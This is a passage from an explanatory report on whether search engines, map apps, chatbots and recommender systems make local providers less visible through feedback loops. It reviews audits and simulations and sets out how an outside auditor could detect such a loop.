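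The audit tested the models under two conditions. In the first, they had to name restaurants within five kilometres of the neighbourhood's centre without a list to choose from. In the second, they received the names and addresses of 100 real restaurants, chosen at random from the same area, and had to pick ten.

| | No list | List of 100 real restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Names that matched no real local restaurant | 31.1% | About 0% |
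| Real restaurants that a model never named to any user | 94.2% | 41.5% |

In the first condition, a model may leave out a restaurant either because it has no information about the place or because it selects others instead. Supplying a list removes the first cause. The 41.5% that remained invisible were on the list every time, but the model didn't recommend them to any of the 320 users.

The figure of 94.2% is less alarming than it sounds, because a dense city neighbourhood can have thousands of restaurants within five kilometres, and 320 lists of ten could not include them all. The 41.5% is more informative. A model choosing at random would almost certainly have suggested all 100 restaurants at least once, while one that gave every user the same ten would have left out 90. The models fell between these extremes, partly because they adapted their answers to the user. For example, the restaurants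 they suggested to the richest users charged more than twice as much per purchase as those suggested to the poorest.

The models were more likely to name restaurants with more Yelp reviews. This link was about 14 times as strong as the link between being named and having a higher average rating. A similar pattern would hurt the valley clinic, which has only three reviews, even if all three are good.

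Neighbourhood income was not significantly linked to the share of restaurants that went unnamed, whether or not the models were given a list. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots overlook restaurants in poor areas more often. Without a list, the models left out a larger share of restaurants in less dense neighbourhoods, but with a list they left out a larger share in denser ones. All five cities are large, so these results provide little evidence about rural areas.

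Chen and colleagues let one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, search the web to test whether this would help it find restaurants it had never learned about. The share of restaurants it never named did not fall in any of the five cities, and it rose significantly in three. Neighbourhoods with low coverage without web search also tended to have low coverage with it. Newer models did somewhat better than older ones from the same company, but they still left out more than 90% of restaurants when they were not given a list.

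Asking a different chatbot would not always help, because the models tended to omit the same places. All five omitted the same 18.8% of the listed restaurants. If their omissions had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 2%.

Chen and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people followed the models' suggestions for 10% of their restaurant visits. Independent restaurants, which a visibility loop might be expected to harm, gained an average of about $14,300 each per year, while each McDonald's lost about $42,400.

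The average combines independent restaurants that gain visits with others that lose them. Under the simulation's formula, any restaurant that a model never names, whether a chain or a family business, loses exactly 10% of its visits. The gains go to the independents that the model does name. The formula also keeps the total number of visits in each neighbourhood constant, so it cannot show whether spending would move between neighbourhoods.

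The simulation covers only the first step of a possible loop. Fewer visits could lead to fewer reviews, which would leave later models with less text about the restaurant to learn from. Chen and colleagues say the conditions for such a loop are present, but they measured the models at only one point in time. Their audit shows that a system can make real places invisible even when it has a complete list. Within these cities, that supports the claim that recommendations exaggerate scarcity, although the pattern follows reviews more closely than income.

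### Crisis helplines, four years apart

When Google detects a search that suggests a risk of suicide, it can display a box with a helpline number above the ordinary results. Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, ran almost 1.6 million automated searches in 11 countries to find out how often the box appeared. They are the only researchers described here who returned to the same searches years later.

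How often the box appeared depended heavily on the language of the search, even within one country. In India in 2017, the box appeared for 91% of high-risk searches in English, 10% in Hindi and none in Telugu. Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated the test in 2021 and extended it to cover 17 countries (*Algorithms without frontiers?*). The table gives the share of high-risk searches that brought up the box.

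| Country and language | July 2017 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 92% | 100% |
| Germany, German | 22% | 90% |
| South Korea, Korean | 20% | 92% |
| India, English | 91% | 100% |
| India, Hindi | 10% | 13% |
| India, Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore, English | 92% | 100% |
| Singapore, Mandarin | 0% | 0% |

The gap between countries narrowed greatly, but the gap between languages within India and Singapore hardly changed. A separate set of Hindi searches in 2021 showed a fall of about two percentage points. In the United States, English searches for help with suicidal thoughts brought up the box 68% of the time, compared with 25% for the same searches in Spanish.

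A shortage of helplines is unlikely to explain differences this large within one country. Google had a number to show people in India who searched in English, although some helplines may not have staff who speak every language. Among these audits, this is the clearest example of search results making help look scarcer than it is. The disadvantaged group is defined by language rather than location, so its situation is only partly comparable to that of a rural valley.

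A feedback loop is probably not the cause. The box appears above the ranked results when Google recognises a certain kind of search, and nothing in either audit suggests that it has to compete for clicks. Google did not answer the researchers' questions, but it may have translated the list of trigger phrases poorly or not at all. Such gaps can last for years even if the system learns nothing from users, and they can close quickly once engineers work on them, as apparently happened in Germany and South Korea.

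A gap that grows between two dates is not enough to identify a loop. An audit would also have to record whether engagement fell before rank did and rule out changes in the software or the services.

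## What do simulations show when a system keeps learning from its own effects?

Researchers can run a system on simulated people and places, with and without retraining, and compare the results. Outsiders cannot run this comparison on Google Maps. In the simulations, retraining often concentrates attention on fewer places or products, but the size of the effect varies enormously, and some algorithms spread attention out instead.

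### How a simulation repeats the cycle

Most of these simulations start from real records of what people visited, bought or listened to. They then repeat four steps:

1. A recommender system trains on the records and gives each simulated person a list.
2. A model of choice picks an item for that person, usually with a formula that favours the top of the list.
3. The program adds the choice to the records.
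4. The recommender retrains on the new records and produces the next lists.

To isolate the effect of retraining, researchers can compare the results with those of a trained-once control, which skips step 4.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compares a recommender trained once with one retrained in every round, using 100 simulated users. In the formula for users' choices, tenth place counts for about 16% as much as first. When the recommender trained once, similar users briefly chose more of the same items than their tastes justified, then their choices diverged again. When it retrained in every round, their choices kept converging, with no matching gain in how well the items suited them.

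*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from the real film ratings of 6,040 people. The average popularity of the recommended films rose under all three algorithms tested. The 1,709 women had supplied only about a quarter of the ratings, and their profiles drifted further from their original tastes than the men's did, towards a mix dominated by men's ratings. This finding concerns a minority of users, whereas the valley clinic belongs to a minority of providers.

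### Restaurants in four US metropolitan areas

Weng and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, which covers restaurants and other food venues in Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They used phone location records from October 2016 to March 2017. They simulated 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas, drawing equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the local income range.

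Each resident keeps a real timetable, including trips to home and work, and the simulation changes only where they eat. For each food trip, the program draws a search radius from the distances that residents actually travelled to reach new places. The recommender lists up to 20 of the highest-scoring venues within that radius, excluding any that are full for the week, and the resident goes to one of them. Every week, the recommender retrains on the previous four months of visits. The six-month timetables repeat for about three simulated years.

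Weng and colleagues counted a venue as lost if residents had visited it in the first four months of real data but no simulated resident had visited it in the latest three months. The table gives the average loss in Boston over the final six months of the simulation.

| What the algorithm ranks by | Lost with weekly retraining | Lost when trained once | Share of loss due to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
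| The person's own past visits (UR-POI) | 45.8% | 15.1% | 67% |
| Similarity to venues the person has visited (ItemKNN) | 21.0% | 5.1% | 75% |
| Visits by similar people (UserKNN) | 61.8% | 19.3% | 69% |
| Where everyone goes next (Markov) | 47.1% | 12.0% | 75% |

The last column is the difference between the two losses, divided by the loss with retraining. For UR-POI, the difference is 30.7 percentage points, which is 67% of 45.8.

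Across all four areas, 21% to 71% of venues ended up without simulated visits, compared with 5% to 30% in the control, where the system was trained only once. Retraining accounted for 55% to 75% of the loss. A high share doesn't always mean a large loss. In Boston, retraining's share of the loss was among the highest for ItemKNN, but it added only 16 percentage points, compared with 42 or 43 for UserKNN.

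The timing is also consistent with a feedback loop. In Boston, the loss levelled off within weeks in the control but kept growing over the three years with retraining. Limits on distance and capacity explain little of the loss, since only 3% of venues went unvisited when residents chose at random among the same reachable venues.

Within a simulation, this is direct evidence that a system's own learning can make things worse over time. But besides not learning from its own effects, the control also keeps the original four months of real visits, which the retrained version drops as they age. Part of the 55% to 75% may therefore come from losing those visits. A third version, retrained every week on real visits that no simulated recommendation had influenced, would help separate the two causes.

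### Quiet neighbourhoods lost the most

Weng and colleagues also examined where the lost venues were. They compared census tracts, small areas the US Census Bureau uses for statistics, and measured each tract's activity as visits per square kilometre in the first four months.

A tract's activity was by far the strongest predictor of whether a venue went unvisited. An increase of one standard deviation in activity, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds of going unvisited by 0.52. If half the venues in an average tract went unvisited, about 34% would go unvisited in a tract one standard deviation busier, and about 66% in a tract one standard deviation quieter.

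Income mattered much less, with an odds ratio of 0.92. In the same example, about 48% of venues would go unvisited in a tract one standard deviation richer than average, compared with about 52% in a tract one standard deviation poorer. Venues farther from the city centre were somewhat less likely to go unvisited, and racial diversity had no clear link to this outcome.

These estimates suggest that having little data is a greater handicap than being in a poor or outlying neighbourhood. But each estimate holds the other characteristics constant, so if poor neighbourhoods tend to be quieter, the income estimate excludes the disadvantage of being quiet. The data also come entirely from large metropolitan areas, so they provide no evidence about remote areas.

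Chance alone would produce some of the link with activity, because a café with two visits in four months can easily drop to none, whereas one with 200 will not. The analysis also covers every venue that ended up unvisited, including those that would have gone unvisited in the trained-once control. It therefore cannot show whether retraining widened the gap between quiet and busy neighbourhoods.

### How the rules affect the losses

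In the main setting, residents follow the recommender on every food trip, so they never try a restaurant because they walked past it or heard about it from a friend. Once a venue has gone four months without a visit, it drops out of the recommender's records and cannot return.

Weng and colleagues relaxed this rule in Boston by having residents follow between 25% and 75% of recommendations and otherwise go where they had gone in real life. Under every algorithm, fewer venues then went unvisited. Nobody knows the right figure for a real app, but following every suggestion is an extreme case. In the chatbot simulation by Chen and colleagues, people followed suggestions for 10% of their restaurant visits.

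The four-month memory is just as important. At the bottom of the page, the valley clinic gets about one look every two months, so it averages one click every four months. It has about a 37% chance of getting no clicks in a given four-month period, and under the simulation's rules it would then disappear for good. If the system kept 13 months of clicks, as Google's Navboost does, the chance of having no clicks on record would be about 4%. A city clinic in the same position with 100 times the traffic would face practically no risk either way.

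A real map app may also list a clinic for reasons other than clicks. Google does not build its database of local businesses from clicks, so a clinic that nobody clicks on is more likely to rank low in the results than to be missing from them.

The simulation also has less data than a large platform would. Every area had more food venues than simulated residents. The location records covered between 65,525 and 290,977 other people in each area, but the recommender does not learn from their visits. The count of lost venues also leaves those visits out, so a restaurant that is busy with these other customers could still count as lost.

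Another rule could exaggerate losses in places with few options. Before a resident chooses from the list, the program rescales the venues' scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest becomes 0, then makes each venue's chance of being chosen proportional to its rescaled score. If the only options were four town practices with scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4 and the valley clinic with a score of 2, the practices would have chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The clinic would have no chance, even though it is on the list. In the examination model used earlier, by contrast, one searcher in ten looks as far as fifth place. Where there are hundreds of options, the lowest-scoring venue may be one that would not have made the list anyway.

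The capacity limit may put quiet venues at a further disadvantage by giving them fewer chances to recover. Each week, a venue can receive at most 1.5 times as many visits as the simulated residents actually made to it in the matching week of the data. Taken literally, this means that a café with no real visits that week cannot receive any simulated ones. The random-choice test used the same limit and lost few venues, so the limit does not cause the loss by itself.

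### When people follow only some recommendations

*The urban impact of AI* (Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo, 2026) describes a related simulation, which used Foursquare check-ins from New York and Tokyo and varied how often people followed the recommender. After cleaning, the New York data covered 1,083 people and 23,459 venues in 2012 and 2013. The recommender trained on the first 210 days. The simulation then replaced the venue choices in the remaining 94 days and retrained the recommender weekly.

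The real records determine what kind of place each person visits next, such as a restaurant or a museum. The person follows a recommendation with a set probability. Otherwise, a standard model of human movement determines whether they return to a familiar place or explore a new one. In that model, someone who has visited 50 places explores about 26% of the time.

The results depended heavily on the algorithm. Mauro and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally visits were spread among venues. When people followed every recommendation from MultiVAE, a neural network, the coefficient rose to 0.70, about 47% higher than with no recommendations. ItemKNN lowered it to 0.44, about 7% below the level with no recommendations. The Tokyo results were similar.

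Under MultiVAE, each person spread their visits more evenly among the places they went, but people increasingly went to the same popular places, and visits became concentrated in Midtown and Lower Manhattan. A user of an app using this model might reasonably feel that it was adding variety to their outings, even while venues in the outer boroughs were losing visits.

These figures do not isolate the effect of a feedback loop, because Mauro and colleagues compared different levels of reliance on a recommender that always retrained, without a control that was trained only once. A system that favoured Midtown from the first day could produce the same pattern without learning further. Retraining MultiVAE daily instead of weekly, or discarding older data, hardly changed the results. This suggests that the retraining schedule mattered little over three months, but the losses in Boston built up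 over three years.

ItemKNN's effect also differed between the two simulations. In New York, it made visits more equal than they were under the model of human movement. In Boston, with retraining, it made them less equal than residents' real visits had been (a Gini coefficient of 0.69, compared with 0.63). The simulations differ in city, data and time span, but also in the baseline used for comparison. An algorithm can appear to spread attention or concentrate it depending on what people would have done without it.

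### Local music in a global catalogue

Small national music scenes face a problem similar to the valley clinic's, because they compete with a much larger supply from elsewhere, although listeners don't have to travel. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated 11,776 users of the music site Last.fm and about 100,000 tracks in *Oh, Behave!* In each of 100 rounds, every user added one of ten recommended tracks to their history, and the recommender then retrained. Before the simulation, an average of 18% of a user's tracks came from their own country.

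After 100 rounds, a neural model called NeuMF recommended 40% less local music than users had originally listened to, which would reduce the local share from 18% to about 11%. MultiVAE recommended 21% less, and BPR, which learns from pairs of items, recommended 7% less. LightGCN, which learns from a network of users and tracks, and ItemKNN produced no significant change.

In the first round, every algorithm except LightGCN already recommended a different share of local music than people had been playing. With retraining, the gap then widened under NeuMF and MultiVAE, but under ItemKNN and BPR the local share seemed to move back towards its original level. Repeated retraining can therefore enlarge or reduce an initial bias, even with the same listeners and songs.

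The differences between countries were also large. The table shows how the local share of users' listening histories changed over the 100 rounds.

| Country | Tracks in the data | Users | Change under NeuMF | Change under ItemKNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39,614 | 1,582 | −3% | −2% |
| Finland | 2,260 | 420 | −35% | +16% |
| Poland | 1,709 | 1,040 | −47% | +29% |
| Japan | 1,796 | 101 | −67% | +19% |
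| Italy | 1,506 | 222 | −57% | +50% |

All the NeuMF changes in the table are statistically significant, but Poland's is the only significant ItemKNN change. The same listeners in Poland ended up with much less local music under one algorithm and more under the other.

A small catalogue does not fully explain which countries were most affected. Users in Norway and the Netherlands, which also had few tracks, saw relatively little change in their overall mix of countries. Lesota and colleagues note that listeners there already played less domestic music than average. In many countries the local share fell without a significant rise in the US share, so tracks from third countries must have filled much of the gap. Lesota and colleagues suspect that local music declined because it was scarce in the data to begin with, not simply because US music crowded it out.

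The simulation's rules probably exaggerate the changes. Every user accepts a recommendation in every round and can never replay an old favourite. The average listening history began with about 194 tracks, so by the end recommendations had supplied roughly a third of it. A real listener who also searched for Polish bands by name would keep adding local music to the data.

### Shopping baskets and playlists

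The data can matter as much as the algorithm. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) tested eight algorithms on both Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, retraining them monthly over two simulated years. The Amazon data covered 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items, and the Last.fm data covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists.

On Amazon, most of the algorithms concentrated purchases on fewer items. SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network of shoppers and products, had the strongest effect. The Gini coefficient of purchases was 0.95 when shoppers followed all of its recommendations and 0.71 when they followed none. In one example, Barlacchi and colleagues raised the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20% to 80%. Purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%.

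On Last.fm, the same algorithms changed overall concentration only slightly. This is compatible with the large losses of local music that Lesota and colleagues found, because the most popular artists can keep about the same share of all listening while listeners in Poland hear fewer Polish songs. A platform-wide measure of concentration could therefore miss serious harm to a small group of providers.

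In both datasets, the growth in concentration slowed over the two years, which suggests that the loop was levelling off. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 1, so a coefficient already at 0.95 can rise only slightly, whatever is happening to the remaining small sellers.

Some of the concentration may also come from the simulated shoppers. When they ignore the recommender, they choose from a set made up of 40% current bestsellers, 40% items they often bought before, and 20% random unfamiliar items, so they would favour popular products even without a recommender.

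### Language models as simulated users

The simulations described so far reduce human choice to a formula. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used a language model to make the choices. They gave it a profile of each user, based on real Amazon histories, and asked it to pick one of five recommended products. The recommender retrained after each of the 15 rounds. The two datasets covered 19,412 buyers of toys and games and 4,905 buyers of office products.

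Exposure generally became more concentrated under all four recommenders tested. The table shows the Gini coefficient of exposure for toys and games.

| Recommender | Round 1 | Round 15 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.598 | 0.907 | 0.309 |
| Mamba4Rec | 0.569 | 0.760 | 0.191 |
| TIGER | 0.933 | 0.970 | 0.037 |
| OneRec | 0.903 | 0.916 | 0.013 |

Exposure ended up most unequal under TIGER, but it had been nearly as unequal in the first round. Inequality grew much more under SASRec but ended slightly lower. An audit of round 15 alone would rank TIGER as the worst of the four but would not show this difference in growth.

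Yang and colleagues warn against treating the size of these changes as an estimate for real platforms. They did not check the simulated shoppers against real behaviour on the same data, ran each setting only once, and had no control system that was trained only once. The simulated shoppers also had to choose something from every list, whereas a real shopper who dislikes all five suggestions can leave or type a search. Still, the results suggest that the trend towards concentration is not just a product of the simple choice formulas in other simulations.

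### What determines the size of the effect

*T-RECS* (2021) introduces a software toolkit for running simulations and uses it to rebuild the one by Chaney and colleagues. In 400 trials for each algorithm, simulated users' choices again converged much more with repeated training than with a single round.

The agreement is less independent than it seems. The original description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance, so the developers tried many versions and kept the one whose results looked most like the original's. They also warn that these programs can produce wrong results without an error message.

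The later simulations are not fully independent either. Pappalardo worked on the Boston, New York and Amazon simulations, and Mauro worked on the first two. Shared methods make the results easier to compare, but they can also repeat the same questionable assumption across projects.

The main differences in design are these:

| Simulation | Share of choices that follow the system | Data used for retraining | Trained-once control |
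|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | 100%, with lower rates tested in Boston | Last four months | Yes |
| Mauro and colleagues | 0% to 100% | All past data, with a moving window also tested | No |
| Lesota and colleagues | 100% | All past data | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | 0% to 100% | All past data at first, later the last 12 months plus the original data | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 100% | All past data | No |

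The choice of algorithm alone can change the loss severalfold. In Boston, LightGCN left 18% of venues unvisited and UserKNN left 62%, with the same residents, distances and capacities. Chance within the simulation has little effect by comparison, since most of the 95% intervals for these losses extend 0.3 percentage points or less either way. The intervals don't measure how realistic the simulation's rules are.

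These simulations also don't let providers respond. Restaurants in the Boston simulation never advertise, change their menus or close. T-RECS tested one kind of response by letting content creators make more of whatever had drawn engagement. Each creator's range became narrower under every recommender, including one that made random suggestions. If doctors or shopkeepers also adapt to what draws clicks, choice could narrow even under a neutral ranking. They could also respond in ways that weaken a loop, such as adding missing opening hours to a listing.

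A simulation that compares a repeatedly retrained system with one trained only once can show that retraining is enough to cause a loss under stated rules, even if quality never changes and nobody is prejudiced. Weng and colleagues showed this for four metropolitan areas and four algorithms. They could not show how large the loss is on Google Maps or any other real service, because that depends on facts about the service that no simulation can supply.

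One of those facts is how many of the visits in the data did not come through the ranking. Suppose an average of two patients a month come to the valley clinic on a neighbour's advice, and the map app records their visits and learns from them. The chance that the app has no clicks or visits to learn from for the clinic in a given four-month period then falls from 37% to about one in 8,000. If the app does not record those visits, or gives them no weight, the chance stays at 37%.

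## How can an outsider tell a loop from low demand or low supply?

Suppose someone in the valley searches for a doctor and sees almost nothing local. There may be few local doctors. Few people may be searching for one, which leaves the system with little information about the doctors who are there. The local clinic may be a poor fit for most searchers, perhaps because it closes at noon. The fourth possibility, and the only one that is a visibility loop, is that the clinic suits most searchers well but ranks low mainly because it ranked low before.

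### What each explanation predicts

A list from a single day can fit all four explanations. They differ in how the list should change over time and in what should happen if the clinic spent a few months at the top.

| Explanation | Pattern over time | After a few months at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Few clinics exist | Results change when a clinic opens or closes, and otherwise hardly at all | Little changes, because there is still only one local clinic |
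| Few people want one | Every clinic in the list gets few clicks, and positions wander without a trend | Little changes, because few people saw it there |
| The clinic is a poor match | People who see the clinic seldom choose it, month after month | It returns to its old place |
| Past low exposure holds it down | People who see the clinic choose it as often as its rivals, but its rank falls after its exposure falls | It keeps some of the gain |

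The gain in the bottom row lasts only if the loop strength is at least 1. Otherwise it fades over several rounds of retraining. A poor match could also keep some of its gain if the system counts raw clicks, since almost any result ranked first gets clicks. That would still be a loop, but it would make a weak clinic too visible instead of hiding a good one.

More than one explanation can also apply at once. Suppose the valley clinic gets 5 clicks a month and a similar clinic elsewhere gets 50. If the valley has a fifth as many searchers, low demand accounts for the drop from 50 to 10. A poor match or a loop could explain only the remaining drop from 10 to 5.

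### Why searches do not measure need

An area can have few searches about a problem even when the need for help is high. *Leveraging Symptom Search Data to Understand Disparities in US Mental Health Care* (Rochford et al., 2023) compared health searches in US counties with and without an official shortage of mental health professionals. Searches about suicidal thoughts made up 0.05% of health searches in the shortage counties and 0.10% in the others, although earlier research had found higher suicide rates in shortage areas. The gap was wider in rural counties, at 0.024% against 0.088%. A company that used these shares to decide where crisis services matter most would give rural shortage counties about a quarter of the weight of other rural counties.

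The Google data give the relative frequency of searches on 422 symptoms and conditions in each county from 2017 to 2021. The researchers selected 71 topics related to mental health, left out counties that were only partly shortage areas, and calculated each topic's share of all symptom searches.

The lower figure is a share of all searches, so it could mean that fewer people searched about suicide or that people searched more about everything else. For instance, after the pandemic began in March 2020, the suicide share fell from 0.057% to 0.038% in shortage counties and from 0.108% to 0.081% elsewhere. People were then searching heavily for COVID symptoms, so the share could have fallen even if the number of suicide searches had not. Residents who never search, perhaps because they have no broadband, do not appear in the data. The study also compares simple averages, without adjusting for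 age or income.

Google's privacy protections may account for part of the gap. *Google COVID-19 Search Trends Symptoms Dataset* (Bavadekar, Dai and colleagues, 2020) explains that Google adds random noise to every count and then drops any figure that the noise makes too unreliable. Under the first release's settings, a topic would need roughly eight searches in a county in a week to be kept. Thinly populated counties therefore lose their rarest topics first, and 105 counties, nearly all of them shortage areas, are missing from the study. An analysis that counts dropped figures as zero will understate rare searches in small places.

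The results fit this worry well, because the shortfall in shortage counties was proportionally largest for the rarest topics. Binge eating had a share of 0.02% there against 0.05% elsewhere, while psychosis had 0.30% against 0.37% and alcoholism 0.93% against 0.97%. The common searches anxiety and headache had a larger share in shortage counties. Rochford and colleagues instead suggest that people with less access to professionals describe distress in broader terms, and both explanations could be true. In urban counties, which should lose less data, the suicide gap was smaller but still statistically significant, at 0.07% against 0.09%.

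The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but the study contains no evidence that people search more about suicide where more people die by it. Clicks on search results are unlikely to measure need any better, since people have to search before they can click.

### Repeated reports of the same fallen tree

City governments have a similar problem. Suppose a parks department hears about ten fallen trees in each of two neighbourhoods, when ten fell in the first and 40 in the second. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that nobody can separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting if the records leave out repeated reports of the same incident.

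Their method uses those repeats. The first report establishes that a tree is down. Every later report, until an inspector deals with it, is evidence of how readily people nearby report such things. Adding up all the incidents of one type gives:

reporting rate = number of repeat reports ÷ total days between first report and inspection

If ten trees each wait 20 days for an inspector and draw 40 repeat reports between them, the reporting rate per tree is 40 ÷ 200, or 0.2 a day. A newly fallen tree would then wait an average of five days for its first report. With only four repeat reports, the rate would be 0.02 a day and the average wait 50 days. The calculation must leave out first reports because trees that nobody reports never enter the data, so counting first reports would make residents look more attentive than they are.

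Liu and colleagues tried this on 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition was first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are harder to notice, took 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Denser, richer and whiter neighbourhoods reported problems faster, as did those with more graduates. The researchers used storms, whose dates are known, to check their estimates. They also found large differences between neighbourhoods in more than 900,000 reports from Chicago, although some of the links with demographics were not the same as in New York.

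The number of reported incidents per tree is a simpler measure, but it had a slight negative relationship with the speed of reporting. A city official who took a high count as a sign that residents report problems quickly would have judged reporting speed slightly less accurately than one who ignored the count.

### What could play that role in search

The method works for incidents that several people can come across independently. Liu and colleagues note that it does not easily handle private problems such as bed bugs or food poisoning. The need for a doctor is private too, and a search company has no first report to confirm that the need exists.

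The nearest equivalent for measuring a clinic's appeal is a record that the app displayed the clinic. Each person who then looks at the listing provides separate evidence of how attractive it is, much as each passer-by does with a fallen tree. This again means calculating clicks per look, which leaves out residents who don't search.

An auditor could estimate how readily residents search by looking for an event that gives many people the same need at once. Suppose a doctor retires in the valley and another retires in a city, each leaving 600 patients without a practice. If there are 60 extra searches for a doctor in the valley over the next two months and 240 in the city, people in the valley search about a quarter as readily. Their usual 100 searches a month might then reflect as much need as 400 in the city.

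The estimate would be rough. Neighbours who all need a doctor in the same month may share the results of one search, which they would have less chance to do at other times. The retiring doctor may also have arranged a successor. A household survey would be slower but more direct, since researchers could ask people whether they had needed a doctor in the past year, whether they had searched for one, and whether they had ever seen the local clinic in the results.

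### An audit that could detect a loop

The audits described earlier could not detect a loop, but they provide much of the method for doing so. The abortion-clinic audit by Mejova and colleagues is a good starting point. An audit designed to detect a loop would go roughly as follows.

1. Build a register of providers without using a search engine. Licensing records and insurers' directories are possible sources, and it is worth comparing at least two. One of the three sources that Mejova and colleagues obtained, a professional association's list, had only 294 clinics when another counted 808. An auditor who had only that list would have mistaken gaps in the records for a shortage of clinics.

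2. Measure need from sources that do not record searches or clicks. For primary care, these could include the number of residents per doctor, the travel time to the next practice, death rates and household surveys.

3. Choose matched places. Mejova and colleagues drew counties from every state, with a mix of large and small populations, incomes, rural shares and political leanings. That suits a study of who gets worse results. A search for a loop needs pairs of clinics that have similar quality, opening hours, rivals and distances from town, but different exposure at the start. The measure of quality should come from inspections or patient surveys if possible, because online reviews may be part of the loop.

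4. Send the same queries every week for well over a year. Google's Navboost keeps 13 months of clicks, so in a shorter audit the clicks from before a change would still be affecting the results at the end. The auditor should save the full list, since a box of three map results would not reveal a fall from fifth place to seventh. Sending some queries twice within a few minutes would show how much the results vary by chance. People also need to check the results by hand. Mejova and colleagues set aside 745 that were neither clinics nor pregnancy centres, including churches, vets and prisons.

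5. Test whether past exposure predicts later rank when quality, distance and supply are the same.

The test could use an equation such as:

later position = a × past exposure + b × quality + c × distance + d × number of rivals + chance

The coefficient a measures how strongly past exposure predicts a clinic's later position after allowing for the other factors. An outsider cannot observe exposure, but can estimate it from the clinic's weekly position, a curve of how often people look at each position on the page, and a guess at the number of searches. Clicks are hidden too, although new reviews are usually public and dated. In a loop, exposure should fall first, then the rate of new reviews, then rank. If rank falls before reviews slow down, something other than a loop probably caused the drop.

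A clear link between past exposure and later position would not be enough to show a feedback loop. A clinic that ranked high last year will usually rank high this year because it still has whatever put it there, such as a well-built website. Comparing each clinic with its own average removes the effect of lasting advantages, but not of changes during the audit, such as the arrival of a receptionist who answers the phone.

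The audit would also have to cover many clinics, because tracking the valley clinic alone would not settle the question, however long the auditor waited. Suppose small clinics gain an average of one review a year, and a fall in rank reduces that by 20%. Among 50 clinics that fell and 50 that did not, the auditor would expect about 40 new reviews against 50 in a year, and chance could easily produce that difference. With 500 clinics in each group, the expected totals would be 400 and 500, and the gap would be more than three times its standard error.

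### Closures, openings and software updates

Better evidence would come from events that change a clinic's ranking for reasons unrelated to the clinic. For example, when the practice in third place closes, the valley clinic moves from fifth to fourth without any change in its care.

The closure also sends patients looking for a new doctor, which could bring every remaining practice more reviews whether or not there is a loop. The practices in first and second place help separate the two effects, because they are exposed to the same extra demand but have not moved in the ranking. If there is a loop, the practices that moved up should gain reviews faster than the top two, and then start to catch up with them in the ranking. Displaced patients may have other reasons for preferring the lower-ranked practices, so the auditor would need to study many closures in different places.

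A temporary closure would be more informative. If the third practice shuts for three months and then returns to its old position, the clinic loses its extra exposure, but a loop would let the clinic keep some of its advantage for a while. Openings instead push other listings down, although a new practice also takes patients directly.

An announced software update can move thousands of listings at once. If a loop is operating, the listings that the update raised should keep pulling away from similar listings that it did not raise, rather than level off after the initial jump. The improvement in abortion-clinic results in autumn 2019 may have come from such an update, but its cause is uncertain, and the audit ended only about two months later, which is too soon to tell whether a loop followed. An update may also change how much weight the system gives to clicks, so it would help to study several.

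### What would count against a loop

Almost any decline can look like a loop in hindsight, so an auditor should decide beforehand which results would count as evidence against one. The clearest evidence would be a large group of good clinics that lost exposure because of a ranking update or a competitor's opening, and then fell no further or recovered over the following year or more.

Other results would show where the cycle breaks. If new reviews stopped but rank did not change, the system probably gives reviews and clicks little weight. If rank fell but reviews kept coming at the same pace, patients must be finding the clinics another way, such as through neighbours or referrals.

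An outsider could also track the valley clinic's rank in a list that doesn't adjust to users' behavior, such as an official directory sorted by distance. If the clinic slips in both that list and the map app, a new practice has probably opened nearby. If it slips only in the app, the cause could be a loop or a change in the app's software.

If an audit is too small, its failure to find a loop is little evidence that none exists. An audit that can detect only a 50% loss of reviews could easily miss a 20% loss. Finding a loop also wouldn't show exactly how the system works. A fixed formula that adds up new reviews could produce the same pattern as a model that retrains every week, and outsiders can't tell which is responsible because they have no version of the model trained only once to compare against.

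### What European law lets researchers see

Outside auditors have to estimate views and clicks that the companies already record. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain some of those records. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that 28 services are covered, after three were added in August 2026. Google and Bing are the only conventional search engines among them. Google Maps is also covered. ChatGPT was added as a search engine in August and has until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

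These companies must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their services, including their algorithms, and then reduce them. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risks listed in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) include harm to public health, consumer protection, non-discrimination, freedom of information and civic debate. The list does not mention places with few services. A researcher could argue that hiding the only nearby clinic harms public health, or that hiding the only local newspaper harms civic debate, but a regulator would have to accept the argument.

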